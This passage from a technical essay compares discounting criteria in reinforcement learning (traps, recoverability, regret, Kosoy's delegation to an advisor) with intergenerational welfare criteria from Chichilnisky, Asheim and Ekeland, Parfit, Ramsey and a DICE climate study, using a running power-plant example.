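With these weights, the nine repair steps lower the scaled value by about 4.4 at step 10,000, 0.45 at step one million and 0.045 at step 100 million. The effect shrinks because the same nine steps take up a smaller share of a longer horizon.

### From discounted value to sublinear regret

The recoverability assumption lets Leike and colleagues connect an agent's expected shortfall from the best value still available with its undiscounted regret, measured from the common start. Without the assumption, the two measures can disagree completely. In an environment with traps, an agent that has ruined its plant has no shortfall, because nothing better is still available, however large its regret. In a recoverable environment, the best value still available is almost as high as it would have been after optimal behavior. Leike and colleagues prove that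 if the expected shortfall tends to zero in such an environment, the regret is sublinear.

The theorem also requires that the discount weights all be positive and never increase over time. If some dates had no weight, or much less than later ones, the agent might accept large losses on those dates, which would still count in full toward regret.

The effective horizon must also grow more slowly than $t$. Geometric weights meet this condition because their horizon is constant. The weights with $\sqrt{t}$ also meet it. At step one million, 99% of their remaining weight lies within about the next 9,200 steps. Hutter's quadratic weights fail because 99% of the remaining weight at step $t$ is spread over the next $99t$ steps. An agent with such a long horizon could repeatedly explore for a fixed fraction of it, each time losing a fixed fraction of all the reward so far.

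An agent that knows the environment and maximizes discounted value has no shortfall, so the theorem covers it too. In the costly upgrade example, an operator with a fixed $\gamma$ of 0.99 never upgrades, and regret grows by 0.01 per step forever. With the weights based on $\sqrt{t}$, the operator waits until the horizon is long enough to justify the loss, at about step 2.5 billion. By then regret has reached about 25 million. It rises by another 1,000 or so during the rebuilding and then stops growing. The theorem guarantees only that regret is sublinear, and doesn't limit how long the agent can take to start doing well.

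Leike and colleagues note that without recoverability, even the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret. For example, the operator with $\gamma = 0.99$ accepts ruin in 1,000 steps for one extra unit now, and the operator's regret grows by 1 per step once the ruin begins.

Leike and colleagues study a version of Thompson sampling that keeps each hypothesis it draws for one effective horizon before drawing again. They prove that its expected shortfall tends to zero in any countable class of environments. Its regret is therefore sublinear wherever the recoverability assumption and the conditions on the weights hold, though the result again gives no rate.

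### Letting the discount factor approach 1

Theorists can also keep geometric discounting, measure regret from the start, and let the discount factor $\gamma$ approach 1. Regret here is $1-\gamma$ times the difference between the best discounted value and the agent's. A class of environments is *learnable* if some family of policies, one for each $\gamma$, has regret that tends to zero in every environment of the class.

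Under this definition, a mistake whose consequences last a fixed number of steps becomes negligible as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If it lowers reward by at most $c$ per step for $n$ steps, it adds at most $c(1-\gamma^n)$ to regret, which is less than $cn(1-\gamma)$. The number of disasters can even grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the effective horizon. But if an agent has a 1% chance of permanently ruining the plant at some fixed date, its regret tends to 0.01. The Heaven or Hell environment and its mirror image are therefore not learnable together.

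*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses the same limit to identify actions that enter traps. An action avoids traps if it preserves the limit of the best scaled value, which in a finite MDP is the optimal gain. For other mistakes, Kosoy measures the possible damage by how fast the best scaled value changes with $\gamma$. In the original plant this rate is at most 900, the span of the bias, and a mistake lowers the scaled value by roughly $900(1-\gamma)$.

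**The same environments can be learnable in this sense but not under average reward.** In the example of working and digging, an agent with $\gamma = 0.999999$ can work 1,000 times and then dig just over 1,000 times. If it finds a treasure, it keeps digging. Otherwise, it works forever. In the plain environment, this single test lowers the scaled value by about 0.001. The agent misses any treasure numbered above 1,000, but as $\gamma$ rises it can work longer before its one test without losing much value, so it finds the treasure in each environment once $\gamma$ is high enough. Under average reward, one policy has to serve for every horizon, so it has to keep testing.

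The limit also does not depend on how long recovery takes. In a class of plants with repairs that last 10 steps, 100 steps, 1,000 steps and so on without end, the loss from one disaster becomes negligible for each plant as $\gamma$ approaches 1. But at any particular $\gamma$, some plants have repairs far longer than the horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 1,000-step repair covers all but about 0.004% of the discounted future, so for this operator it is practically equivalent to permanent ruin.

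Kosoy's main theorem concerns traps that the agent cannot learn about safely by itself. The agent may delegate an action to an advisor, who never enters a trap and who always has more than some minimum probability $\epsilon$ of taking an action that is best in the long run. There are $N$ hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and $A$ actions. Once $\gamma$ is high enough, some policy has regret below

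$$C\left(N^6\ln N\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+A\right)(\bar t+1)(1-\gamma)\right)^{1/4}$$

under every hypothesis, where $C$ is a constant and $\bar t$ is the average, over the hypotheses, of Kosoy's measure of recoverable damage.

The algorithm repeatedly draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It takes an action itself only if the advisor has some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis, which means the action is safe under all of them. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. It also discards hypotheses that have become very improbable. If it discards the true one, the agent could enter a trap, but the algorithm lowers its threshold for discarding as $\gamma$ rises, so the probability of this error tends to zero.

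The number of delegations grows only like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, but the regret bound also falls slowly. Extending the effective horizon from a million steps to $10^{12}$ divides the bound by about 32. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useful only once it falls below 1. With 100 hypotheses, $N^6$ is $10^{12}$, so even without the other factors, this requires a horizon of more than $10^{12}$ steps.

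### Sacrifices for promises that never come true

Learnability protects an agent only if the true environment is in the class of environments the agent considers. Otherwise, finite sacrifices can add up even when no environment in that class contains a trap.

Suppose action X gives a loss of 0 and action Y gives a loss of 1. The agent also sees a 0 or a 1 at every step, and each 1 it sees adds a loss of 10. Its actions don't affect these observations, so it should always choose X. The agent doesn't know this, but its early experiments show no connection between its actions and what it sees.

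Then the observations start to spell out a message in Morse code. The message says that the agent's actions have made no difference so far, but that the agent will get 1,000 steps of zeros if it chooses Y until step 1,000. The agent does so, and the promised reward does not come. A new message contains an apology and a promise of 10,000 zeros for choosing Y until step 10,000. That promise fails too, and the next is 100,000 zeros for choosing Y until step 100,000.

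A Bayesian agent, which maximizes expected discounted reward given its prior beliefs, may comply each time. Its prior has to give substantial weight to each hypothesis on which the promise for step $10^n$ is true, and very little weight to such messages appearing for any other reason. Once a message has repeated often enough, the agent thinks it at least 50% likely to be true. Suppose that choosing Y at step $t$ then offers an even chance of saving 10 at step $10t$. The agent accepts if

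$$\tfrac12\cdot 10\,\gamma^{9t} > 1, \qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad t < \frac{\ln 5}{9(1-\gamma)} \approx \frac{0.18}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.999999$, the agent keeps choosing Y until about step 179,000. The scaled loss is about 0.16, compared with 1 for choosing Y forever. The loss stays at about 0.16 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because the time the agent spends choosing Y grows in proportion to the horizon.

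None of the agent's hypotheses contains a trap, since each promise involves a finite sacrifice and a reward of finite length. The class of hypotheses is learnable, but it doesn't include the true environment, in which every promise is false, so the learnability guarantee doesn't apply. The agent loses no average reward here, because for any fixed $\gamma$ it stops choosing Y after finitely many steps.

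The example relies on a contrived prior. An agent with a more natural prior might find it about as plausible that ignoring the message brings the reward, in which case it would have little reason to comply. It is unclear whether a prior that favors simple hypotheses would always protect the agent from such promises.

The table lists which losses count as recoverable under each criterion.

| Criterion | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
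|---|---|---|
| Same optimal gain from every state | Any finite loss, however large | Any permanent fall in the best average, however small |
| Recoverability in Ryabko and Hutter | Any loss after which the best upper limit of the average is still attainable, however slowly | A permanent fall in that limit |
| Value-stability | Losses that cost a vanishing share of $k$ to make up after $k$ bad steps | Losses that cost a fixed share of $k$ to make up |
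| Assumption of Leike and colleagues, fixed $\gamma$ | Losses from past mistakes that shrink toward zero at later dates | A disaster of constant size that can happen at any date |
| The same assumption, growing horizon | Losses of bounded size and length | Permanent losses, and losses that last a fixed share of the horizon |
| Learnability as $\gamma \to 1$ | Losses of fixed size and length | Traps entered with a fixed probability, and sacrifices that grow in proportion to the horizon |

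## Should either weighting be accepted?

In welfare economics, each reward can stand for the welfare of one generation, so the choice of weights is a question of fairness. With γ = 0.99, an operator who discounts accepts the permanent ruin of later generations for one extra unit now, while an operator who maximizes the gain imposes any finite loss on the present for the smallest lasting improvement. In 1996 the economist Graciela Chichilnisky objected to both and proposed a criterion that combines them.

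### Two kinds of dictatorship

Chichilnisky considers infinite streams of welfare $u = (u_0, u_1, \dots)$ on a scale from 0 to 1. A criterion $W$ gives every stream a number, which must rise whenever any generation becomes better off. Write $u_K x$ for the stream that follows $u$ up to generation $K$ and $x$ after that. Chichilnisky, in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, then requires two things:

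- **No dictatorship of the present.** $W$ is a dictatorship of the present if $W(u) > W(v)$ holds exactly when there is some $N$ such that $W(u_K x) > W(v_K y)$ for all $K > N$ and all streams $x$ and $y$.
- **No dictatorship of the future.** $W$ is a dictatorship of the future if $W(u) > W(v)$ holds exactly when there is some $N$ such that $W(x_K u) > W(y_K v)$ for all $K > N$ and all streams $x$ and $y$.

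Under a dictatorship of the present, once one stream ranks above another, no change to sufficiently distant generations can reverse the ranking. Discounting has this property. Suppose γ is 0.99 and two streams differ by 0.01 in discounted value multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Changes to both streams from generation 528 onward can shrink this difference by less than 0.01 in total, so they cannot reverse the ranking.

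The long-run average is a dictatorship of the future, because it stays the same when any finite number of generations gain or lose.

"Dictatorship" is a strong word for what discounting does, because every generation has some weight and the cutoff depends on the streams being compared. If the streams differ by only 0.0001, the cutoff moves from generation 528 to 986. If they are identical for the first 10,000 generations, later generations determine the ranking.

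### A discounted sum plus a long-run term

Chichilnisky proves that a criterion can satisfy both axioms. Her example has the form

$$W(u) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \lambda_t u_t + \varphi(u),$$

where the weights $\lambda_t$ are positive and have a finite sum, and $\varphi$ depends only on the long run. For a stream that converges, $\varphi$ can simply be the limit. For other streams, a standard theorem guarantees that a suitable extension exists, but leaves open which one to use.

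She also proves a converse. If a criterion satisfies the axioms, is continuous, and trades off two generations at a rate that does not depend on how well off they are, then it has this form, with $\varphi$ not identically zero. The constant trade-off makes $W$ linear, so $W$ amounts to a way of assigning weight to sets of generations. A theorem of Yosida and Hewitt splits any such assignment into weights on individual generations and a remainder that gives no weight to any finite set. The axioms require both parts, because the first alone would be a dictatorship of the present and the remainder alone a dictatorship of the future.

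Asheim and Ekeland (2015), in *Resource Conservation across Generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky Model*, study a version that combines normalized discounted value with the long-run average. With equal weights, it becomes

$$M = \tfrac12(1-\gamma)V_\gamma + \tfrac12\,g.$$

The plant's rewards do not lie between 0 and 1, but rescaling them would not change any ranking. The table applies the mixture with γ = 0.99.

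| Plan | Normalized discounted value | Gain | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, never upgrade | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One extra unit now, ruin at step 1,000 | 1.00996 | 0 | 0.505 |
| Upgrade at step 0 | −8.55 | 1.01 | −3.77 |
| Upgrade at step 500 | 0.937 | 1.01 | 0.974 |
| Upgrade at step 683 | 0.99002 | 1.01 | 1.00001 |
| Upgrade at step 1,000 | 0.99959 | 1.01 | 1.00479 |
| Upgrade at step 2,000 | 0.99999998 | 1.01 | 1.00499999 |

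An operator who uses the mixture refuses to accept late ruin in exchange for one unit now, as does an operator who maximizes the gain. Like an operator who discounts, this one also refuses to upgrade immediately. However, the operator would accept ruin at step 1,000 in exchange for more than about 100 extra units now.

If a disaster and ruin would begin at the same step, the disaster is worse when that step is 213 or earlier, and ruin is worse when it is 214 or later.

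### Why no upgrade date is best

For an upgrade at step $k$, the mixture comes to

$$M_k \approx 1.005 - 4.776\,\gamma^k.$$

Each postponement shrinks the discounted loss and leaves the gain at 1.01, so upgrading later is always better. Upgrading at step 683 or later is also better than never upgrading. As the upgrade date moves later, the value approaches 1.005 but never reaches it. An operator who keeps postponing the upgrade to get a higher value never upgrades and ends up with 1.

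Randomizing the upgrade does not produce an optimal policy. If the operator upgrades with a probability of one in a million at each step, the mixture is about 1.0045, and lower probabilities bring it closer to 1.005, but at a probability of zero it drops to 1. A mixture of average and discounted reward may therefore have no optimal policy of any kind, even in a finite MDP, although each criterion alone has one.

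Asheim and Ekeland find the same problem in Frank Ramsey's model of economic growth, where each generation divides output between consumption and saving. No path is best, because delaying the response to the long-run term always raises the discounted part. In *Sustainable exploitation of a natural resource*, Figuieres and Tidball also report that no best path exists for renewable resources, and propose a way to cope with this.

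The mixture is also time-inconsistent. At step 0, the operator favors the plan to upgrade at step 1,000. But if the operator reapplies the mixture at step 1,000, upgrading immediately is worth −3.77 and waiting another 1,000 steps is worth 1.00479. The discounted part now gives the approaching loss its full weight, while the weight on the gain is still one half. *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity* traces such reversals to a general conflict between stationarity and avoiding a dictatorship of the present. Stationarity requires that two streams with the same beginning keep their ranking when that beginning is removed.

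An operator who kept the original weights for each date would not reverse plans in this way, but would still have no best date, because step 1,001 would remain slightly better than step 1,000.

A discount rate that falls to zero can restore an optimum. Chichilnisky states that her renewable-resource problem has a best path if and only if the rate falls to zero. Hutter's quadratic weights also imply such a rate, and adding the gain to them leaves the best date for the upgrade near step 200,000, because the gain is 1.01 for every date. Chichilnisky also cites tentative evidence that people use annual rates of 15% or more for periods up to about five years and only about 2% over a century, but how people choose is weak evidence about what is fair.

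### A different operator at every step

Asheim and Ekeland respond to both difficulties by treating the generations as players in a game. Each generation applies the mixture from its own date and predicts what its successors will do. In the upgrade example, every operator prefers to leave the loss to a successor, so none upgrades and the long-run term has no effect. Similarly, Asheim and Ekeland find that when capital is scarce and very productive, the generations save exactly as much as they would under discounting alone.

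The long-run term can matter when the choice is whether to preserve something. Suppose that at every step a buyer offers a single payment of 150 for the plant, replacing all rewards from that step on. An operator who discounts with γ = 0.99 sells, since keeping the plant is worth only 100. Under the mixture, selling is worth 0.75 and keeping the plant forever is worth 1, so an operator who expects successors to keep the plant will keep it too. But if the next operator is going to sell, keeping it one more step is worth only 0.7475, so the present operator sells now.

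Both patterns are self-sustaining. Asheim and Ekeland also find several equilibria in their model, some of which conserve more of a natural resource than discounting would. To choose among them, they assume that each generation settles on an almost best equilibrium and expects later generations to do the same. In the plant example, each generation would then keep the plant. This is a strong assumption, because a generation cannot bind its successors.

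### Discounting for the chance of survival

A small weight on distant generations is easy to explain if the discount factor represents the chance of surviving each step. Ng (2003), in *Appropriate discounting of future utilities need not be the dictatorship*, argues that people who will almost certainly never exist should have almost no influence on present choices. He calls Chichilnisky's criterion unacceptable because it gives the infinitely distant future more weight than its probability warrants.

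This objection is strong in the plant example. With a hazard of 1% per step, the plant will almost certainly close before step 1,000, and it has no chance of lasting forever. Under the mixture, it would still be worth giving up almost 100 units now to prevent a ruin at step 1,000.

Peter Hammond, another economist, derives survival weights from an idea of impartiality. He considers someone who must choose a policy without knowing which person they will be. They could assume an equal chance of being anyone if the population were finite, but in an infinite population equal chances would add up to zero or infinity rather than one. Hammond instead makes each person's chance proportional to the probability that their generation will exist. If there are a million people in each generation and the survival rate is 0.99, the expected number of people who ever live is 100 million. A person in generation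 $t$ then has a chance of $0.99^t$ divided by 100 million, which gives the usual discount weights.

This works only if the expected number of people is finite. In the example, the argument fails if each generation is at least 1.0101% larger than the last, because population growth then offsets the hazard. Hammond also restricts the argument to background hazards that policy cannot affect, such as supervolcanoes. Risks that people create have to be included in the calculation separately, like an operator's own carelessness.

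Chichilnisky later joined Hammond in this defense. They also describe a case in which her mixture is an expected value. The equal mixture is one if the plant has a 50% chance of facing a 1% hazard at every step and a 50% chance of lasting forever. The gain then represents welfare if the plant lasts forever, when total welfare would be infinite. This answers Ng only if lasting forever has a positive probability, and the weight on the gain should then equal that probability.

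On this interpretation, an operator should also learn from the plant's survival. After 1,000 steps, the odds that the plant will last forever are about 23,000 to 1. The operator would now rather upgrade immediately than never, so the earlier reversal disappears. Waiting one more step is still better than upgrading now, and there is still no best date for the upgrade.

### Discounting for time itself

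The philosopher Derek Parfit argues in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981) that a difference in timing has no moral importance in itself, so he rejects any discount for time as such. At a discount rate of 5% a year, harm next year counts over 16,000 times as much as the same harm in 200 years.

He agrees that distant predictions are often less reliable, but says we should then discount them for their improbability. Probability does not fall by the same percentage every year, and some predictions become more likely to be true the further ahead they reach. His position is therefore compatible with survival weights, provided they follow the actual risk.

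Parfit treats the other common reasons for discounting the same way. If later people will be richer, extra money may do them less good, but this is no reason to discount harm to those who will be poor. An early benefit may be worth more because people can reinvest it, but nobody can reinvest the enjoyment of a beautiful landscape. We may owe more to our children than to our grandchildren, but he doubts this is a reason to care more about the fifth generation than the sixth. He adds that such ties make no difference when our acts may inflict severe harm.

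In 1928, Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible." To avoid infinite totals, he measured how far each generation falls short of bliss, the highest attainable welfare, and minimized the sum of the shortfalls. If bliss is 1.01 per step at the plant, upgrading immediately gives a total shortfall of 1,000.1. Each step of waiting adds 0.01, so upgrading immediately is best, and never upgrading gives an infinite shortfall.

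Chichilnisky objects that this method leaves too many streams unranked. Careful operation without the upgrade falls short by 0.01 in every period, while permanent ruin falls short by 1.01. Both total shortfalls are infinite, so the method can't rank the two streams, even though ruin is clearly worse. Overtaking criteria can rank them.

Another objection is that equal weights may require enormous sacrifices from early generations. If each unit that the first generation gives up yields a small benefit forever, the undiscounted total keeps rising until that generation has given up nearly everything. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered this a reason to discount.

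Parfit thinks that anyone who believes in a limit on sacrifice should state that limit directly. A discount rate also applies where no extra sacrifice is at stake. Suppose we can prevent either a disaster today or one ten times as large in 300 steps, and either would require the same sacrifice. With γ = 0.99, the larger disaster counts about half as much as the smaller one, so an operator who discounts prevents the smaller one.

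### The mixture in a climate model

In *Climate policy without intertemporal dictatorship*, Botzen, van den Bergh and Chichilnisky (2017) compare these approaches in DICE, William Nordhaus's model of economic growth and climate change. They maximize α times the discounted sum of welfare plus (1−α) times undiscounted welfare in the model's last period, around 2200. Classical utilitarianism here means summing welfare without discounting up to the end of the model. The table gives their results with Nordhaus's estimate of climate damage.

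| Criterion | Emissions cut in 2015 | Emissions cut in 2105 | Warming in 2105 | Warming in 2195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting at 1.5% a year | 16% | 44% | 2.69°C | 3.47°C |
| Classical utilitarianism | 25% | 67% | 2.40°C | 2.36°C |
| Mixture, α = $10^{-9}$ | 18% | 46% | 2.71°C | 3.27°C |
| Mixture, α = $10^{-10}$ | 5% | 100% | 2.75°C | 2.31°C |
| Mixture, α = $10^{-11}$ | 100% | 100% | 1.04°C | 0.94°C |
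| Last period only, α = 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.04°C | 0.94°C |

The results depend almost entirely on the weight given to the last period. A weight of 1/60, its share as one of the model's 60 periods, gives the same policy as ordinary discounting. The policy barely changes even when the last period's weight is about a billion times that of the discounted sum. If the weight is 100 times larger still, the policy is to end emissions immediately. Chichilnisky has suggested setting the weight by the marginal value of a resource at the point of extinction, but Botzen and colleagues acknowledge that this does not give a definite number.

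With α = $10^{-10}$, early generations emit freely and a later one has to stop abruptly, much as the plant's operator leaves the upgrade to a successor. Botzen and colleagues say that generations in the middle receive too little concern and that classical utilitarianism gives a smoother path. DICE does have a best policy under the mixture, because postponement must end by the model's last period. Asheim and Ekeland criticized an earlier version of the study for using that period in place of the infinite future and for leaving time inconsistency aside. Botzen and colleagues reply that people always make climate decisions with finite horizons in mind.

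Peak warming also depends on the damage estimate and the discount rate. Under α = $10^{-11}$, warming peaks at 1.27°C instead of 1.04°C with a damage estimate by the economist Martin Weitzman. The peak is higher because his estimate, though it rises steeply at high temperatures, is lower for moderate warming. Reducing the discount rate to 0.1% raises the peak under Nordhaus's damage estimate to 2.00°C, because the lower rate increases the discounted sum and the last period therefore has less influence.

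When only the last period counts, gross output in 2195 is $322 trillion, compared with $815 trillion under classical utilitarianism. The lower temperature avoids climate damage worth only about 1% of output. Since the saving rate is the same in every run, the policy that is supposed to maximize welfare near the end should make it much lower than under classical utilitarianism. This casts doubt on the figures for the smallest values of α.

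### What the dispute turns on

**An infinite future.** If the world has no chance of lasting forever, a term for the infinite future needs some other justification. In *Sustainable development*, Chichilnisky (2010) accepts that life on Earth will end, but argues that her criterion is still a reasonable guide to long finite futures. In her resource model, a planner who weights $T$ generations equally stays longer near the highest sustainable level of welfare as $T$ grows. The best path under her criterion, when one exists, approaches the same level.

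Two paths to the same level can treat people very differently. If the plant will last more than 100,010 steps, an operator with equal weights upgrades immediately to collect the extra income for as long as possible. An operator who uses the mixture with a fixed γ wants to upgrade as late as possible. The plant ends up rebuilt in both cases, but different generations bear the loss.

If only the chance of extinction justifies discounting welfare, the right rate depends on evidence about that chance. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, harm in 200 years keeps about 82% of its weight, and at 1.5% it keeps about 5%. But an extinction risk of 1.5% a year would give humanity only about a 23% chance of surviving the next century. Anyone who doubts that the risk is so high needs another reason for discounting at 1.5%, and Parfit argues that timing alone is not one.

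When one owner receives all the plant's rewards, accepting a finite loss now for a lasting improvement can be an investment. When each reward belongs to a different generation, the people who suffer the disaster may get nothing from the later income. Gain, Ramsey's method and the mixture all ignore this difference. The mixture only changes which generation bears the loss. With γ = 0.99, it favors accepting a loss of a trillion for an extra millionth per step, provided that the loss comes at step 3,666 or later.

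A limit on sacrifice must account for how badly off each generation becomes. *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity* proposes a criterion especially sensitive to the worst-off generation, and shows that it has an optimal path in a familiar model of capital accumulation. If the plant's operator gives equal weight to normalized discounted value and the lowest reward at any step, the upgrade is unacceptable at every date, because it lowers that minimum from 1 to −99. But after one disaster the minimum is already −99, so this part of the criterion gives no further reason to avoid another disaster or permanent ruin.
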